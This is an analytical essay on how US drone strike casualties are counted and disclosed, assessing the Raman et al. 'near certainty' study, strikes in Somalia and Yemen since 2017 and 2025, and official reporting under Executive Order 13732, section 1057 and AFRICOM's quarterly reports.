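Most later studies use figures from one of three organisations. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism is a non-profit newsroom in London, New America is a think tank in Washington, and the Long War Journal is a website run by another Washington think tank, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. All three relied on press reports. Those from Pakistan relied heavily on anonymous Pakistani officials, because there was very little first-hand reporting from the areas struck.

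The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Our methodology* explains how its reporters counted strikes and deaths from 2010 to 2020. They counted missiles that hit one place within an hour as one strike. When credible sources disagreed about the number of dead, the Bureau recorded a minimum and a maximum. If only one source reported dead civilians, or other sources contradicted it, the Bureau entered a range from zero to the highest number reported, so these reports raised only the maximum. It revised its figures as new evidence came in, and also drew on court filings, leaked documents and three of its own field investigations in Pakistan. It did not count militants, because the word is politically charged and has no accepted legal definition. It could name fewer than a third of the more than 3,000 people reported killed.

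In *Counting Drone Strike Deaths*, written for the Human Rights Clinic at Columbia Law School, Grut and Shah (2012) checked the three organisations' counts for Pakistan in 2011 by recounting deaths in the news reports the organisations had cited. They found reports of 72 to 155 civilian deaths, with 52 of the dead identified by name. The Bureau had counted 68 to 157, the Long War Journal 30, and New America 3 to 9.

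Grut and Shah traced the differences to four causes. The organisations used different numbers of news sources, and only the Bureau also used material from outside the media. New America and the Long War Journal sometimes kept an early figure after the press had corrected it, and the organisations sometimes left out numbers that appeared in their own listed sources. New America also had a separate category for dead people whose status was unknown, and adding them brings its minimum for 2011 to about 30. Grut and Shah did not claim that their own total was correct, since even a careful recount of news reports repeats the reporters' errors.

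The definition of a strike can also change the totals. Common Dreams (2016) cites the Bureau's estimate that 124 civilians were killed in Yemen between 2009 and 2015. A later study of drone strikes there also draws on the Bureau, but puts the toll at 72 over a decade. The 2009 attack on al-Majalah probably explains much of the gap. The Bureau names 44 civilians killed in that attack, but a count limited to drone strikes leaves them out because they were killed by cruise missiles.

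In 2019 the monitoring group Airwars took over the Bureau's work on Yemen, Somalia and Pakistan and applied its own method. The Bureau had estimated 10 to 58 civilian deaths in Somalia. Airwars added ground operations and newly released government records, and raised the estimate to between 71 and 139 deaths since 2007. So any claim that a rule saved lives depends partly on which group's figures the researcher used.

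### The near certainty study

Raman and colleagues made the most ambitious attempt to connect a rule to the death toll. They asked whether civilian deaths in Pakistan dropped abruptly when the Obama administration moved from requiring "reasonable certainty" to requiring "near certainty" that no civilian would be hurt. For the death counts, they used the midpoint of each range in the Bureau's figures. One of them, Sarah Kreps, had helped develop the moral hazard argument against drones.

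Comparing the average before the change with the average after it would not settle this. If deaths were already falling steadily, the later average would be lower under any rule. Regression discontinuity in time looks for a sudden jump instead. The researcher chooses the date on which the rule took effect, fits one straight line to the monthly deaths before that date and another to the deaths after it, and measures the gap between the two lines at the date itself. In simplified form:

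*deaths in a month = a + b·t + J·D + c·t·D + error*

Here *t* is the number of months since the cutoff, and is negative before it. *D* is 0 before the cutoff and 1 afterwards. The terms with *b* and *c* let the trend have a different slope on each side, and *J* is the size of the jump. Months close to the cutoff get more weight than distant ones. *J* can be attributed to the rule if everything else affecting civilian deaths changed only gradually around that time.

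Raman and colleagues set the cutoff at July 2011, almost two years before Obama's speech. Officials had told them that the stricter standard spread through the government 18 to 30 months before the announcement. They then searched statistically for the point where the trend broke and found July 2011, with a margin of error from May to August.

They estimated that the new standard led to about 12 fewer civilian deaths a month and about 2 fewer per strike. They also estimated that "precision", the share of the dead who were not civilians, rose by 19.6 percentage points. Finally, they ran a simulation that assigned each strike after the cutoff the civilian toll of a randomly chosen earlier Obama strike. They repeated this 5,000 times and compared the average result with the actual toll. The difference was 320 civilian deaths.

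The raw totals in their study are easier to interpret than the model. The per-strike rates and shares below follow from those totals.

| Period | Strikes | Civilian deaths | Civilian deaths per strike | All deaths per strike | Civilian share of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 2011 | 263 | 607 | 2.3 | 8.6 | 27% |
| July 2011 to May 2013 | 106 | 83 | 0.8 | 6.4 | 12% |
| After May 2013 | 61 | 7 | 0.1 | 5.5 | 2% |

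Civilian deaths per strike fell by about two-thirds after July 2011, then by more than four-fifths after Obama's speech. The first row includes the Bush years, and 81 of its civilian deaths came in one month, October 2006. Without those deaths, the early rate would still be about 2 per strike, so the decline does not depend on that month.

### How well the result holds up

Reported civilian deaths fell so much that most disputes about the data don't cast doubt on the decline. It is much less certain that the decline happened suddenly in July 2011 or that a rule caused it.

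One weakness is how Raman and colleagues chose the date. The interviews left a window of about a year, and they used the death figures to choose a month within it. They then tested whether the same figures jumped in that month. Picking the sharpest break in a noisy series and then testing it makes a jump look more significant than it is. The interviews are also weak evidence. Of the two interviewees the study names, Luke Hartig of the National Security Council had helped write the standard and had an interest in its success, and Jamil Jaffer had been a lawyer for congressional committees, which did not carry out strikes.

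The estimates are also imprecise. Raman and colleagues report three versions of each. The cautious version, which they label "robust", accounts for uncertainty in the method's correction for bias. The p-values below give the chance of seeing a jump at least this big if there had been no real jump.

| Outcome | Estimate, 16 to 22 months each side | p-value | Estimate, 48 months each side | p-value |
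|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths per month | −12.6 | 0.07 | −8.5 | 0.14 |
| Precision, in percentage points | +19.6 | 0.09 | +11.9 | 0.15 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | −2.2 | 0.10 | −1.1 | 0.23 |

None of the six estimates is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and with the longer window none is significant at 10 per cent. The estimates also shrink by a third to a half when the window widens. A chance run of deadly strikes shortly before the cutoff could produce this pattern. The March 2011 attack on a meeting of tribal elders killed some 40 people four months before the July cutoff, and the method gives a lot of weight to each month that close to it.

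Raman and colleagues found no abrupt change at the cutoff when they analysed individual strikes instead of monthly totals. They argue that the policy aimed to reduce the overall toll, but each strike had to pass the near-certainty test, so its effect should be clearest in individual strikes. They also found that the average strike killed fewer civilians after the cutoff than before, but a gradual decline would also produce that difference.

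Some of the numbers are inconsistent. The text describes 351 strikes, but the table adds up to 430, the figure the same three researchers give in Brookings' *Biden can reduce civilian casualties during US drone strikes. Here's how*. The text counts 61 months before the cutoff and 43 after it, but the table's averages imply 51 and 53. The campaign had been running for 85 months by July 2011, so months without strikes appear to be missing. If so, "twelve fewer deaths a month" means twelve fewer in each month with a strike, and the check for a change in the number of strikes leaves out the months in which a pause would show up.

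The measure of precision also calls for caution. Raman and colleagues describe it as the share of the dead who were intended targets, but the Bureau had no way of knowing whom the CIA intended to kill. Raman and colleagues subtracted reported civilians from total deaths, which counts every unidentified person as a combatant. Critics had attacked the government for a similar practice. The Council on Foreign Relations cites officials who told the *New York Times* that the administration counted all military-age men in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later cleared them.

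A different dataset might not have shown a break in 2011. Grut and Shah found in 2012 that New America had counted at most nine civilian deaths in Pakistan in all of 2011, too few for a fall of twelve a month. They give good reasons to prefer the Bureau's count, but the timing of the break depends on using it.

Simple arithmetic gives a figure close to the estimate of 320 lives. If the 167 later strikes had killed an average of 2.3 civilians each, about 385 would have died instead of 90, a difference of 295. Both calculations assume that without the rule nothing else would have reduced the deaths.

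### What else changed in 2011

Several other things did change. Raman and colleagues note that militants may have learned to behave in ways that made crews wait longer, and that the most dangerous commanders may have been dead by 2011, leaving fewer targets worth a strike. They doubt these explanations because neither the number of strikes nor the number of combatants killed jumped in July 2011. But with about a hundred months of noisy data, failing to find a jump is weak evidence that nothing happened.

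Smaller weapons may also explain why fewer civilians died per strike. The *Washington Post* reported in April 2010 that the CIA had begun using lighter missiles in Pakistan to spare bystanders. But lighter missiles should also kill fewer militants per strike, and the number of dead not labelled as civilians fell only from 6.3 per strike before July 2011 to 5.6 in the next period and 5.4 after May 2013. Most of the fall in deaths was among civilians. If reporters labelled the dead in the same way throughout, this favours the explanation that crews chose their timing or targets better.

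Better intelligence fits that pattern, since the CIA had spent years building a network of informants along the border and its analysts had more practice. Raman and colleagues argue that technology is not a competing explanation, because the rule determines how much risk to civilians a commander may accept with any given technology. This is only partly convincing, because a commander whose standards never changed would still kill fewer bystanders if he could see them more clearly. Their better argument is that skills and equipment improve gradually, so they should produce a gradual decline rather than a sudden drop. That argument depends on the sudden drop, which is the least certain of their findings.

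The crisis with Pakistan is the rival cause that best matches the date. In January 2011 a CIA contractor shot two men dead in Lahore. Pakistan released him in March, and the strike on the tribal elders came the next day. On 2 May American commandos killed Osama bin Laden in Abbottabad without telling the Pakistani government. That November the *Wall Street Journal* reported that American diplomats and military officers had complained that large strikes were damaging relations with Pakistan. The White House had reviewed the campaign over the summer, and the CIA had then agreed to give the State Department more say in strikes and to warn Pakistani leaders of more of them in advance.

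The stricter standard may have taken hold during that review. If so, the crisis led to the rule, and the statistics cannot separate their effects. This explanation also fits what officials later told Heupel and colleagues, who found that supporters of the 2013 rules hoped the rules would ease Pakistan's resentment.

A standard for all undeclared war zones should also have applied in Yemen, but strikes there rose from about one a month in 2011 to more than one a week in 2012, and the September 2012 attack at Sarar killed 12 civilians. Raman and colleagues explain in their Brookings article that strikes in Yemen and Somalia were sometimes held to looser rules because they protected forces on the ground. If officials applied the new standard mainly in Pakistan in 2011, that again suggests they adopted it to deal with a problem in Pakistan.

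### The disagreement with Jaffer, and the order of events

Jameel Jaffer, a civil liberties lawyer, wrote in 2016 that Obama's stricter limits seemed "to have had an effect only at the margins". In an article for the Modern War Institute, Raman and colleagues replied that critics such as Jaffer had looked for the effect in the wrong year, because they assumed that the standard began with Obama's May 2013 speech, although it had been operating since 2011.

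The raw figures partly support both sides. Civilian deaths per strike fell from 2.3 to 0.1, but about 70 per cent of that drop came before the speech, so measuring from May 2013 misses most of it. The later decline was still substantial. Drones killed 83 civilians in the 22 months before the speech and 7 in the years after it. Jaffer's point is stronger if it concerns the Presidential Policy Guidance itself. If the standard was already in force in 2011, the Guidance recorded a practice that officials had already adopted on this issue.

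The order of events matters more for judging scholarship's influence than the exact size of the effect. Most of the main works on armed drones came out after civilian deaths in Pakistan had begun their steepest fall, so those works cannot have started the decline.

Alston's 2010 report, the ACLU's lawsuit and the running counts of deaths came early enough to have influenced the adoption of the new standard. So did protests in Pakistan, which could reach the White House more directly through the American embassy. The later literature could still have helped to maintain or tighten the standard, since the death rate kept falling in 2012 and 2013 as that literature grew. The casualty figures are consistent with this, but changes in intelligence and targets during those years could also explain the decline.

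### Somalia and Yemen after the 2017 rules

If strict rules had kept deaths down, looser ones should have raised them. President Trump's first loosening of the rules is a messy test of this. In 2017 his administration declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which in effect brought in what New America called "war-zone targeting rules" (quoted in Small Wars Journal's *Somalia's Endless War*, 2026).

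The number of strikes rose steeply under Trump. Obama launched 48 in Somalia in eight years, according to Common Dreams. Garowe Online's *US airstrikes in Somalia killed up to 174 people in 2025* (2025) cites New America's count of 219 in Trump's first four years, about nine times as many per year. In Yemen, US Central Command said it carried out more than 120 strikes in 2017. The pace there then dropped, and Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Hidden Costs of Precision* counts 36 confirmed drone strikes in 2018.

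Changes in civilian deaths are harder to establish. For 2016, the last full year under Obama, Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* preserves the Bureau's count of four to six civilians killed in all strikes outside areas of active hostilities. New America found that the 219 strikes in Somalia killed 6 to 31 civilians, or at most one for every seven strikes. On those figures, looser rules allowed many more strikes, but civilian death rates stayed far below those of the early strikes in Pakistan. Airwars' estimates for Somalia are higher, but they cover all the years since 2007.

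The military's own casualty figures are of little use. Daphne Eviatar of Amnesty International told The Intercept (2019) that US Africa Command claimed to have killed 800 terrorists in 110 strikes. She thought it "just not plausible" that none of the dead were civilians. Al-Shabaab controlled much of the territory where the strikes took place, so reporters could seldom visit the sites, and some deaths may have gone unreported.

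The rules alone don't easily explain Pakistan's record. Civilian deaths there did not return when Trump loosened the rules in 2017, and the strikes stopped in 2018. The data used by Raman and colleagues run to 2019, so the seven civilian deaths after May 2013 include any from strikes under Trump. He launched only a handful of strikes in Pakistan, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that conditions on the ground and the supply of targets can matter as much as the rules. Trump's rules also kept the near certainty standard for civilians on paper, with exceptions for some countries, so the loosening is a better test of the rules on whom officials could target than of the protections for bystanders.

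### Strikes since 2025

The second loosening brought a larger rise in strikes. In 2023, under Biden's rules, the US military conducted 18 air strikes and one ground operation in Somalia and assessed that it had killed 120 people, none of them civilians, according to New America's *How Many People Does the U.S. Assess it Killed in Somalia*. In 2025, US Africa Command counted 124 air strikes. New America's *A Guide to Trump's Second-Term Military Strikes and Actions* (2026) lists 126 operations for that year, and the Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026) lists 132 strikes. All these totals include strikes by crewed aircraft as well as drones.

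The counts differ partly because AFRICOM stopped reporting its strikes clearly. New America's *How Many Strikes Has AFRICOM Declared in Somalia in 2025?* (2025) describes more than a month of press releases that did not give the number of strikes. Researchers had to write to AFRICOM to learn that there had been ten.

The rise has continued at nearly the same rate. The command counted at least 104 US airstrikes in Somalia in 2026 up to 29 November (DeCamp, 2026). Before Trump returned to office, the record for a full year was 63, set in 2019 during his first term.

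The new rules made this campaign easier to run, but they were not its only cause. In 2025 the United States gave air support to forces from Puntland, a region in northern Somalia, who were fighting to drive Islamic State out of the mountains there. The Long War Journal found that at least 77 of the year's 132 strikes hit Islamic State, and it attributes the total partly to this offensive. Biden's main rules already exempted strikes in defence of partner forces, so some of these strikes might have gone ahead without the change.

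Early figures showed little change in deaths per strike. New America's *AFRICOM Provides Death Tolls for 2025 Strikes* (2025) reports that the first 14 strikes of that year killed about 76 people, just over five each, compared with about six per operation in 2023. AFRICOM again reported no civilian deaths. It stopped publishing casualty estimates later in 2025, so nobody can repeat the comparison for the period when most of the strikes took place.

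DeCamp's *US Announces Its 91st Airstrike of the Year in Somalia* (2026) cites *The Guardian*'s finding that American strikes on Jamaame in November 2025 killed 12 civilians, eight of them children. The newspaper also reported that the United Arab Emirates, flying drones from a base it shares with American forces, had apparently killed civilians in Puntland in undeclared strikes. One of these strikes killed two men gathering frankincense. A count of declared American strikes would leave those men out, and American rules may not have applied to the strike that killed them.

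There is no comparable running total for Yemen. ACLED, a conflict-monitoring project, recorded about 700 air and drone strikes there between 2021 and mid-2025. Many were part of the American campaigns against the Houthis, the movement that controls the capital. Those were open attacks on a large armed force that was firing at ships, so they offer little evidence about the rules for killing individual suspects. Sterman found that American officials deny the reports of more recent drone strikes on al-Qaeda in Yemen.

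The Pakistani figures and the two occasions when the rules were loosened suggest that the rules affected the number of strikes. We don't know whether each strike became more dangerous for civilians, because the government stopped releasing casualty information at about the same time as it relaxed the rules.

### Harm that death counts miss

Bertolotti, Milliff and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Impact of Drone Strikes on Civilians Using Call Detail Records*, measured a kind of harm that none of these counts includes. They obtained more than 12 billion phone records from a large Yemeni mobile company for January 2010 to October 2012. The records covered about 6 million subscribers, a number equal to nearly half the country's adult population. Each record showed which towers handled a call or text, and so roughly where the phone was.

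News reports listed 108 American strikes in those months. Bertolotti and colleagues analysed 74 of them, leaving out 34 in rural areas without phone coverage. They defined exposed people as those who made a call within 15 miles of a strike around the time it happened. They then compared how far these people travelled each day with how far they had travelled two days before the strike.

On the day of a strike, people nearby travelled 24 per cent farther than usual, an extra 6.5 kilometres on average. Three weeks later they were still travelling about 2.5 kilometres a day more than before. Some 4,500 subscribers, about one in twenty of those exposed, left the area for at least a day. Half returned within five days, but roughly a quarter stayed away for more than a month. Nearly all of those who left went to government-held territory, which suggests they were civilians rather than fighters retreating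 to al-Qaeda's strongholds.

About 90 per cent of the strikes caused no reported civilian deaths, but people fled from those too. In March 2012, for example, a strike on Khanfar Mountain killed 18 al-Qaeda fighters and, by the Bureau's count, no civilians. Within a day, about one in twenty of the people living nearby had left. A strike that killed ten civilians led to about 41 more long-term displacements than one that killed none.

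Bertolotti and colleagues think fear of another strike best explains the scale of the reaction. Witnesses in Pakistan had described the same fear to Stanford and New York University researchers, but their testimony could not show how common it was. The phone records are from another country, but they cover all of one phone company's customers, whether or not anyone had asked them about drones.

The comparison with other kinds of violence is less secure. Five large attacks without drones, including a factory explosion and a bombing at the presidential palace, displaced only 1.7 per cent of the people nearby. But this is a very small sample, and people in a city may have less reason to leave after a single bombing than villagers in a war zone. Civilians may also have been fleeing the Yemeni army, which was attacking al-Qaeda's territory when American strikes peaked in 2012. Bertolotti and colleagues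 checked for overlap with al-Qaeda attacks and American raids, and found that movement had not increased in the days before strikes. That makes the army's offensives a less likely explanation for the sudden departures, though they may have kept some people from going home.

The near certainty standard covers only deaths and injuries, so a strike that makes everyone in a village flee can still meet it. The phone records cover the 18 months before July 2011 and the 16 months starting that July. Bertolotti and colleagues found little difference between how people reacted to earlier and later strikes.

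## Disclosure and official casualty reporting

For most of the 2000s the US government would not confirm that it was carrying out drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, although officials discussed them anonymously with reporters. Moorehead, Hussein and Alhariri (2017) examined how this changed between 2002 and 2017 in *Out of the Shadows*, a report for a human rights clinic at Columbia Law School and the Sana'a Center for Strategic Studies, a Yemeni research institute. They found that the government began to explain its legal reasoning in 2010, after lawsuits and heavy pressure at home and abroad, and made its most important disclosures in 2016.

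### Speeches before documents

The government first publicly defended the legality of the strikes in Harold Koh's speech of March 2010. The ACLU had sued for records only nine days earlier, so its lawsuit probably came too late to prompt the speech, but Alston had been asking for the legal basis since the previous year.

In March 2012 Attorney General Eric Holder explained when the government believed it could kill an American citizen abroad. The next month John Brennan acknowledged in a formal speech that the United States used drones to kill al-Qaeda members outside Afghanistan. In May 2013, when he announced the Presidential Policy Guidance (PPG), Obama formally admitted for the first time that American strikes had killed civilians.

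These speeches gave the public the government's legal conclusions but not the memoranda behind them. None of the speeches included a list of strikes or a death toll.

### The freedom of information suits

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records and sue if an agency refuses to release them. Agencies may withhold classified material, but when the ACLU asked the CIA for its records on drone strikes, the CIA would neither confirm nor deny that it had any. It argued that admitting even an interest in the subject would reveal a secret. A federal judge accepted this argument in 2011. An appeals court rejected it in March 2013 because Obama, Brennan and the former CIA director Leon Panetta had all discussed the strikes in public. The CIA then had to admit that it held records, but later rulings let it keep nearly all of them secret.

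The *New York Times* and the ACLU had more success obtaining the Justice Department's memorandum on killing Anwar al-Awlaki, who died in a drone strike in Yemen in September 2011. A trial judge ruled against them in January 2013. A month later NBC News published a leaked summary of the department's reasoning, and the department then officially released it. In April 2014 an appeals court held that the government had disclosed so much of its argument that it could no longer keep the memorandum itself secret. A redacted version came out that June.

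In both cases the courts relied on what officials had already made public. Officials had defended the strikes partly to answer their critics, and each defence weakened the claim that the subject was too secret to discuss. The critics' arguments may therefore have helped get documents released, although no judge had to agree with them about the ethics of drones. The leak to NBC also contributed.

The ACLU sued for the PPG in 2015 and got the redacted text in August 2016. Trump's 2017 rules became public only after Biden had suspended them. Heupel and colleagues would call these disclosures coerced, since the government acted under pressure from the courts and conceded little. The suits made the rules public sooner than they would otherwise have been, but too late for outsiders to influence the wording. Moorehead and colleagues add that many memoranda on particular strikes were still secret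 in 2017.

### The official count of July 2016

The government published its first overall death toll on 1 July 2016, the day Obama signed Executive Order 13732. The figures came from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies. Its *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016) covers 473 strikes between Obama's inauguration in January 2009 and the end of 2015. It puts combatant deaths at 2,372 to 2,581 and non-combatant deaths at 64 to 116. On those figures, non-combatants made up 2 to 5 per cent of the dead.

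ODNI acknowledged that non-governmental estimates of non-combatant deaths for the same period ranged from more than 200 to slightly more than 900. Even the lowest of these was over 70 per cent above the government's highest estimate.

ODNI attributed the gap mainly to the government's better information. Its analysts had video, intercepted communications and informants' reports from before and after each strike, so they might know that a man the press called a civilian belonged to an armed group. ODNI also warned that terrorist organisations planted false stories in the local media that some outside counts relied on.

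These explanations are plausible, but outsiders could not test them because ODNI gave only a single total for seven years. Long War Journal's *US government releases data on ‘counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities’* (2016) points out that the total combined drone strikes with strikes by crewed aircraft and special operations raids, and that ODNI did not specify the countries. Part of the disagreement was about definitions. Officials could classify someone as a combatant because he played a soldier-like role in a group, even if nobody had seen him fight. Two investigators could therefore agree on who had died and still report different numbers of civilians.

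In October 2016, human rights groups asked the White House to investigate ten past attacks that, according to The Intercept, had allegedly killed about 137 civilians. That was more than the government's highest estimate for all 473 strikes, so either some of the allegations were wrong or the official count was too low. A National Security Council spokesperson replied that the administration was "not in a position to speak to specific operations".

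The next summary raised a similar problem. ODNI's *Summary of 2016 Information Regarding United States Counterterrorism Strikes* (2017) counts 53 strikes, 431 to 441 combatant deaths and one non-combatant death. ODNI said it had found no discrepancies with "credible reporting" from non-governmental organisations, but the Bureau of Investigative Journalism had counted four to six civilian deaths for that year. ODNI did not explain which reports it considered credible.

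### Totals without incidents

The government acknowledged 526 strikes in the two summaries, but a family in Pakistan could not tell from them whether it had counted their relative, or in which category. Moorehead and colleagues therefore looked for official acknowledgements of individual strikes. The Bureau had recorded 721 strikes in Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen between January 2002 and May 2017. The government had specifically acknowledged about 153 of them, roughly one in five.

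Most of those acknowledgements came in 2014 or later. The government began regularly announcing strikes in Somalia in 2014 and in Yemen in 2016, but it acknowledged almost none in Pakistan, where the CIA ran the campaign. This pattern fits Zenko's 2013 argument for moving the CIA's strikes to the military.

In July 2016 Amnesty International cited the new executive order when it asked the CIA about Mamana Bibi, the grandmother whose death Amnesty had documented three years earlier. The Intercept reported that the CIA never answered. Moorehead and colleagues found no clear procedure for survivors or bereaved families in the three countries to submit a claim or receive compensation.

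### The reporting clause and section 1057

ODNI published the 2016 figures because Executive Order 13732 required it to. According to Small Wars Journal, ODNI had to publish each year the number of strikes outside areas of active hostilities and a range for combatant and non-combatant deaths. It also had to describe its sources and methods and give general reasons for any differences from outside counts. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) notes that this requirement began with calendar year 2016.

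In January 2017, shortly before leaving office, the Obama administration issued the 2016 summary, the only annual report produced under the reporting requirement. The Trump administration published nothing for 2017, and in March 2019 Trump revoked the requirement, which a White House spokesman called superfluous.

By then Congress had separately required the defence secretary to report each year on civilian casualties from US military operations, under section 1057 of the defence act for 2018, which Trump signed in December 2017. Loucks (2026) explains in *The Assessment Gap in U.S. Counter-Terrorism Strikes* that the report is due by 1 May. The department must publish the unclassified version at the same time, unless the secretary certifies in writing that publication would threaten national security. Loucks managed counterterrorism aid to East Africa at the State Department until 2025.

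The two duties overlapped much less than the word "superfluous" suggests.

| | Reporting clause of Executive Order 13732 | Section 1057 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose operations | All US agencies, including the CIA | US military only |
| Where | Outside areas of active hostilities | Everywhere |
| Which deaths | Combatants and non-combatants | Civilians |
| Detail | Totals for the year | Date, place and toll of each incident |
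| Outcome | One annual report, then revoked in 2019 | Still in force |

When Trump revoked the clause, the CIA no longer had to contribute to any regular public count, and the public lost the official total of strikes and combatant deaths outside war zones. But section 1057 required the military to describe individual incidents, which ODNI had never done.

Most of the deaths in the early section 1057 reports came from open wars rather than targeted killing. Dawn's *US military releases civilian casualty figures for 2018* (2019) reports nearly 800 civilians killed in 2017 and about 120 in 2018, and links the drop partly to the slower pace of operations against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Anadolu Agency's *US military operations leave 132 civilians dead in 2019* (2020) attributes 108 of those deaths to operations in Afghanistan. Congress passed section 1057 at the height of the air war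 against Islamic State, so that war is at least as likely a reason for the law as two decades of writing about drones.

### Amnesty International in Somalia

The clearest case of a critic's work leading to an official admission concerns US Africa Command (AFRICOM), which runs American military operations in Somalia. In March 2019, Amnesty International's *The hidden US war in Somalia* reported that 14 civilians were killed and eight injured in five incidents in Lower Shabelle, a region near the capital, Mogadishu. Amnesty's researchers interviewed 65 witnesses and survivors and studied satellite images (Baldor 2019, *U.S. military admits civilian deaths in Somalia airstrike*). They found credible evidence that the United States was responsible for four of the attacks and thought it plausible that US forces had carried out the fifth.

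AFRICOM rejected Amnesty's findings on the day they were published. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *U.S. Africa Command Statement on the Amnesty International Report* (2019), it said that Amnesty had submitted 13 allegations over the previous five months and that none had proved correct. AFRICOM pointed out that Amnesty's staff could not visit the sites, and argued that al-Shabaab had an interest in inventing civilian deaths and could force local people to support its claims.

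Three days later, on 22 March, General Thomas Waldhauser, AFRICOM's commander, ordered a review of its strikes, according to Stars and Stripes. On 5 April AFRICOM admitted that a strike near the town of El Burr on 1 April 2018 had killed two civilians, a woman and a child. A lower-level unit had found credible evidence of the deaths in 2018 but had not reported it to headquarters. For about a year, senior officers had told Congress and the press that American strikes in Africa had killed no civilians.

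AFRICOM's *U.S. Africa Command commander-directed review reveals civilian casualties* (2019) attributes the review to more frequent strikes and to Amnesty's and Congress's continuing interest in civilian deaths. Few official documents on drone strikes name a critic as a reason for acting. The finding had gone unreported for about a year before the review uncovered it, and it would probably have remained unreported otherwise. Amnesty deserves only part of the credit, because members of Congress were also asking questions.

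The El Burr strike was not one of Amnesty's five cases. Amnesty International USA replied that its researchers had looked into it as one of 15 strikes but had not found enough evidence to include a full account. Amnesty's report prompted AFRICOM to search its files and admit deaths that its own staff had recorded, but the command did not accept the cases that Amnesty had documented or change its view of the testimony behind them.

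The admission was also incomplete. In July 2019 The Intercept published details from an internal AFRICOM file obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The command had tracked 14 allegations of civilian casualties in Somalia in 2018 and judged two credible, both from ground operations. In one, a raid by American-backed forces on an Islamic school, a Somali news site reported that five children and a teacher had died. In the file, AFRICOM blamed al-Shabaab for using human shields. In the other, gunfire wounded a young woman during a battle between Kenyan troops and al-Shabaab. AFRICOM had disclosed neither case, and its spokesman was still telling reporters that El Burr was the only case of civilian casualties it had found credible.

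### AFRICOM's quarterly reports

In March 2020, a year after Amnesty's investigation, AFRICOM announced that it would publish a quarterly list of new allegations of civilian casualties, with the result of each completed assessment (AFRICOM 2020). General Stephen Townsend, Waldhauser's successor, presented this as part of a wider review of how the command tracked civilian casualties, and the announcement did not mention Amnesty. The evidence that Amnesty influenced the quarterly reports is therefore weaker than the evidence that it influenced the 2019 review. But the command would have had little apparent reason to start publishing the status of outside allegations if nobody had been making them.

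Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Review Confirms Civilians Killed in 2019 Somalia Airstrike* (2020) reports that the first edition covered 91 airstrikes in Somalia and Libya over 14 months, and 27 incidents in which people had alleged a total of 90 civilian deaths. AFRICOM confirmed two deaths, from a strike in February 2019. According to PBS (2020), the command received online allegations about that strike soon after it happened, then took more than a year to finish its review.

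Critics kept some access after that. AFRICOM's *U.S. Africa Command Civilian Casualty Assessment Quarterly Report* (2021) states that the command was still studying recommendations from a meeting with non-governmental organisations that March. In August 2025 the command returned to the El Burr strike, after civil society groups had sent it new information and investigators had re-examined the video with new methods and conducted more interviews. Its *U.S. Africa Command Quarterly Civilian Harm Assessment Report* (2025) concludes that the strike, more than seven years earlier, had probably killed a third civilian, a teenage boy.

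Amnesty's work affected what the command admitted, but there is no sign that it reduced the number of strikes. PBS counts 63 American strikes in Somalia in 2019, up from 47 the year before, and another 39 in the first four months of 2020.

The latest edition on AFRICOM's *Civilian Harm Report* page is the 22nd, which covers the quarter ending 30 June 2025. Loucks found in September 2026 that AFRICOM had not published the next four, which would have covered its largest sustained strike campaign. Pentagon policy requires commands to assess reports of civilian harm, but does not require them to publish the results every quarter.

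The command had already stopped publishing casualty estimates for its strikes. International Business Times UK's *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing Strikes In Somalia* (2026) quotes the command's explanation in spring 2025 that it was "temporarily refraining" while the new administration settled its policy. Capital FM's *AFRICOM still ‘very transparent’, Langley says amid casualty disclosure concerns* (2025) reports that AFRICOM's commander, General Michael Langley, insisted in May 2025 that the command was still very transparent, and that the command cited operational security for releasing less.

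Loucks gives a good reason to doubt the security argument. In January 2024 the command announced that a strike had killed six al-Shabaab members and no civilians. By August 2026 its announcements gave only a date, the group attacked and the distance to the nearest town. Both kinds of announcement ended with the same sentence about withholding information on units to protect operations, so the command had been able to publish death tolls under the same security rule. *US Announces Its 91st Airstrike of the Year in Somalia* notes that the command's announcement of a strike near Jamaame on 5 November 2026 still gave no casualty figures.

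### The report on 2025

The section 1057 report on 2025 reached Congress on 10 August 2026, more than three months late. Zahn (2026), in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps*, dates the report's public release to late August. The Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, counts 153 civilians killed and 243 injured in its *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026). Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the Pentagon counted two killed and two injured for 2024.

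All the deaths and injuries counted for 2025 came from three airstrikes in Yemen that April, during the open campaign against the Houthis:

| Date | Place | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 April | Sanaa | 5 | 25 |
| 17 April | Ras Isa port | 80 | 171 |
| 28 April | Saada | 68 | 47 |

The Pentagon's written description of the strike on a migrant detention centre in Saada swaps the numbers of dead and injured shown in its table. Only the table's figures add up to the totals given there.

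These figures cover every kind of US-operated weapon, not only drones, and the Pentagon did not say which aircraft carried out the three strikes. The increase from two deaths to 153 therefore does not show that drone strikes became more dangerous.

The Pentagon decided that condolence payments were "not appropriate" in any of the three cases and did not explain why. The units involved relied on intelligence, images and published sources. They interviewed no witnesses and visited no sites because the areas were contested.

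In *Total Whitewash*, Turse (2026) cites a higher count from the Yemen Data Project, a monitoring group, of at least 238 civilians killed and 467 injured in the campaign. Some of the difference may be because US Central Command, which ran the campaign, was still assessing 15 other incidents that non-governmental organisations had reported. US Africa Command had three open cases in Somalia. The Pentagon does not say in its report whether one of them is the November 2025 attack on Jamaame that *The Guardian* investigated.

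Such assessments can take a long time. The Pentagon has only recently accepted that a January 2018 raid in Al Baghdadi, Iraq, killed eight civilians and injured 14.

### Why the boat strikes counted as zero

In September 2025, US forces began attacking boats in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific that the administration said were carrying drugs. Turse puts the death toll for that year at more than 120. Loucks counts at least 221 deaths in at least 66 strikes by September 2026. The Pentagon's report lists no civilian casualties from the boat campaign.

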